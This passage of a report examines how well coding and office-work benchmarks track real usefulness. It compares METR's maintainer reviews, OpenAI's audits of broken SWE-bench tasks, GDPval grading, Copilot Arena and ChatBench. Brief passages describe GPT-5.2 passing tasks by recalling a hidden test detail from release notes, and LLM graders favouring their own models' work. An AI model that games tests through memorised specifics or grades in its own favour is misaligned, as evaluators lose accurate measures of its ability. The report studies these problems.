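| pytest only | 43.1 | +23.7 | 10.5 |

The overall widening is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. It shrinks when METR includes only models that led the field at release, which excludes GPT-5. It also reverses for scikit-learn. METR calls the widening weak evidence.

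Even a clearly widening gap would not have shown that the tests were becoming less reliable. If maintainers always accepted the same share of passing changes (58% after the adjustment), the gap would always be 42% of the test score and would grow as scores rose. The oldest model passed the tests on about 32% of the problems and the newest on about 66%, so the gap would have grown from 13 points to 28. That is about 12 points a year, slightly more than METR measured, so the share of passing changes that maintainers would accept seems to have held roughly steady.

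This conclusion is tentative, because each model had only 30 to 63 passing changes and the study could have missed a moderate fall. The newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the study cannot show what happened in 2026. *Are LLMs not getting better?*, a forum post about the same data, questions METR's gently rising trend line for the maintainers' acceptance rates. Five models are too few to determine the shape of that trend.

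Some weak evidence also suggests that maintainers would rank the models differently. METR converted both kinds of verdict into a time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, at which a model succeeds half the time.

| Model | Horizon by tests | Horizon by maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
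| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

Three of the ten pairs of models are in opposite orders, and one pair is tied. GPT-5 falls from second place to joint last, which fits METR's finding that its code quality was substantially worse than that of Anthropic's models. However, SWE-bench problems vary little in length, so these horizon estimates are unstable. METR considers only the difference in level to be robust.

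### Tests that reject correct work

METR assumed that a maintainer would reject any change that had failed the tests. To check this, it had maintainers review failing changes for 27 issues, and found a valid change for only one of them. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) suggests that tests reject valid changes more often on the hardest problems.

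OpenAI took the 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and had at least six experienced engineers examine each one. They found serious faults in 59.4%:

- In 35.5% of the problems, the tests demanded details that a correct solution does not need. One set of tests imported a function called "get_annotation", a name that never appears in the problem description. A valid solution with a differently named function failed.
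- In 18.8%, the tests checked features that the description left out. One original change had fixed three issues, and its tests covered all three, but the model saw a description of only one.
- The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

That makes about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the benchmark, and the engineers did not examine 362 of its problems. Epoch AI estimated that 5% to 10% of the problems are flawed. METR's single case out of 27 does not show which figure is more accurate, because its 95% confidence interval reaches 19% and METR did not choose the failing changes at random.

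OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark with longer tasks, but withdrew that recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken. An automatic filter first flagged 286 tasks. AI agents then investigated these, with a researcher making the final decision, and found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark). Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task independently of the agents and found 249 broken (34.1%).

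Some of these faults can raise scores, because low-coverage tests let incomplete fixes pass. The engineers identified low coverage as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review. The filter relied partly on records of failed attempts, so it may have missed tasks that models passed too easily.

METR's and OpenAI's findings are compatible. METR mostly examined changes that had passed and found tests that were too lenient, while OpenAI examined SWE-bench Verified problems that a strong model often failed and found tests that were too strict. These errors may partly cancel in an average score, but not necessarily for any particular model.

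### Why faulty problems matter most near the ceiling

Faulty problems have little effect on a ranking when the models' scores are far apart. If SWE-bench Verified has 82 faulty problems and 418 sound ones, a model that solves 60% of the sound problems leads one that solves 40% by about 84 problems. It would stay ahead even if it failed all 82 faulty problems and the weaker model passed them all.

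A few faulty problems can decide how the top models rank. Suppose model A solves 97% of the sound problems and none of the faulty ones, and scores 81%. Model B solves 92% of the sound problems but also passes 31 of the faulty ones, and scores 83%. Model B ranks higher even though it solves fewer of the sound problems.

GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible to solve from the description alone. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description did not mention, and the model's reasoning showed that it had memorised the parameter from the project's release notes. Thirty-one problems are worth 6.2 points on this benchmark. The best published score had risen by 6.0 points in the six months before the audit, from 74.9% to 80.9%, so differences in what models have memorised could affect scores as much as half a year of apparent progress.

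SWE-bench Pro had the same problem by the time of its audit. The best score on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The engineers judged 65.9% of the tasks sound and found that another 9.4% mainly had tests that were too easy to pass. A model that passed all of these would score 75.3%, so the best model must also have passed some tasks, at least 5% of the total, that the engineers had marked as having other faults, such as overly strict tests or missing requirements. It may have guessed or remembered what the tests checked for, or the engineers may have judged some tasks too harshly.

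### Experts and an automatic grader on office work

Unit tests cannot score a legal memo or a sales presentation, so *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) used experts to judge such work directly. OpenAI built the benchmark, which has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, based on the real work of professionals with an average of 14 years of experience. For a public subset of 220 tasks, experts from the same occupation compared a model's work with a human professional's without being told which was which. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. The experts rated the work of the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, as better than or as good as the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons.

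Because expert review is expensive, OpenAI also built an automatic grader based on GPT-5. A verdict counts as 1 if the model's work is better, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if the human's is better. Agreement between two verdicts is 1 minus the difference between them, so a tie and a win count as half agreement. Agreement averaged 65.7% between the grader and experts, and 70.8% between experts.

Some agreement occurs by chance, which makes the two figures look closer than they are. If chance alone produced 55%, the experts would be 16 points above it and the grader 11, or about two-thirds as far. Chance agreement depends on how often the model wins. GPT-4o won 12.5% of its comparisons. Ignoring ties, two graders who picked winners at random in that proportion would agree 78% of the time, compared with 50% for a model that wins half its comparisons.

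Patwardhan and colleagues found that both kinds of agreement were highest for weaker models, whose work was easier to tell from a professional's. Agreement should therefore fall as models approach the human standard, even if neither the grader nor the experts get worse at judging. More worryingly, the grader agreed less well with experts on the work of OpenAI's stronger models. The researchers link this to models' known tendency to favour their own answers.

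Unlike the maintainers' verdicts, a loss to a professional does not mean the work is unusable. When other experts re-examined tasks that GPT-5 had lost, their most common rating of its work was "acceptable but subpar". They rated it bad or catastrophic about 29% of the time, and 23% of the time they judged it better than the professional's after all.

The experts also rewarded presentation. Claude Opus 4.1 was strongest on layout and formatting, GPT-5 was strongest on accuracy, and Claude came first overall. When the researchers told GPT-5 to check how its files looked before submitting them, its win rate with human experts rose by 5 points. The files really had improved, since more than half of its PDFs had previously contained stray black squares. But this also shows that a developer can raise expert ratings without making the content more accurate.

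*Joules-to-GDP* (2026), a study of the economic value that AI systems produce per unit of energy, also used LLM judges on GDPval tasks. Three judges from different companies compared models' work with experts' work, and any two of them gave the same verdict 72.3% to 77.2% of the time. One judge, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, matched human experts on 23 of 32 comparisons (71.9%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 55% to 84%). This sample is too small to show whether the newer judge is better than OpenAI's grader. The study also measured agreement differently, counting a win and a tie as the same result.

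### What programmers choose and what users achieve

Programmers also judge code more quickly when they accept or ignore a coding assistant's suggestion. *Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) collected these choices through a free extension for a popular code editor. The extension showed completions from two models, one above the other, and the programmer accepted one with a keystroke or kept typing. Over three months, 1,642 people cast 11,604 votes on 10 models while doing their own work.

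The researchers compared the resulting ranking with three automatic benchmarks (LiveBench, LiveCodeBench and BigCodeBench) and found Spearman correlations of 0.10, −0.15 and −0.10. The correlation with Arena's chat votes was 0.48 overall and 0.62 for coding questions. But with ten models at most, a correlation of 0.10 has a 95% confidence interval of about −0.6 to 0.7, and the interval for 0.62 is about 0 to 0.9. Five of the models were also similar in strength, which lowers any correlation. The results suggest that the benchmarks predicted this ranking poorly, but they do not prove that chat votes predicted it better.

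Part of the mismatch arises because the editor often needed code to fill a gap between existing lines, which many chat models did badly until Chi and colleagues devised special instructions. On a separate test of gap filling, the instructions raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's success rate from 56% to 73%. The ranking may depend partly on how well each model responded to them. Programmers also voted after a median of 7 seconds, before they could know whether the code would cause trouble later, so a maintainer in METR's study might well reject some of the code they accepted.

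*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) measured what people achieve with a model instead of what they prefer. It used 396 MMLU questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Paid volunteers answered some questions alone and others after chatting with GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, and earned a bonus for each correct answer. The researchers also gave each full question directly to each model 50 times.

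On its own, GPT-4o was 25 points more accurate than Llama. When people used the models, its lead shrank to 9 points if they could turn to the chatbot immediately, and to 5 points if they first tried the question themselves. The better model also ranked first on the benchmark, but its lead there was much larger than the gain to users from choosing it. Because the study compared only two models, it cannot show how often a longer ranking would change if it were based on people's results.

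A model's accuracy alone on individual questions was a poor predictor of users' accuracy with it, with a correlation of about 0.45. If users had simply reproduced the model's own results, the correlation would have been 0.88 to 0.94, below 1 only because of random variation.

The main reason was that people often left out information from the benchmark's question or asked a related one instead. Only 34% of the conversations followed the pattern assumed in a benchmark, in which the user copies the question almost exactly, receives an answer and submits it. Chang and colleagues looked at more than 300 conversations in which the user gave a wrong answer to a question that GPT-4o always answered correctly on its own. The model had stated the correct answer in only 36% of them. Users also corrected some of the models' mistakes, especially Llama's, which helps explain why the gap shrank.

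The low correlations show how poorly a score can track usefulness when the test differs from the user's task from the start. They are not evidence of decay, because neither study followed its comparison over time.

To make such studies cheaper, Chang and colleagues trained GPT-4o to imitate their users. On new questions, the simulated users' accuracy correlated with real users' accuracy at 0.63 for GPT-4o and 0.65 for Llama. Training raised the simulator's correlation by 22 to 26 points, but giving the model the full question achieved 0.49 and 0.61, so the simulator's advantage over this method was small for Llama. The simulator learned from conversations with two models from 2024, so researchers would have to check it against real users again before relying on it for newer models.
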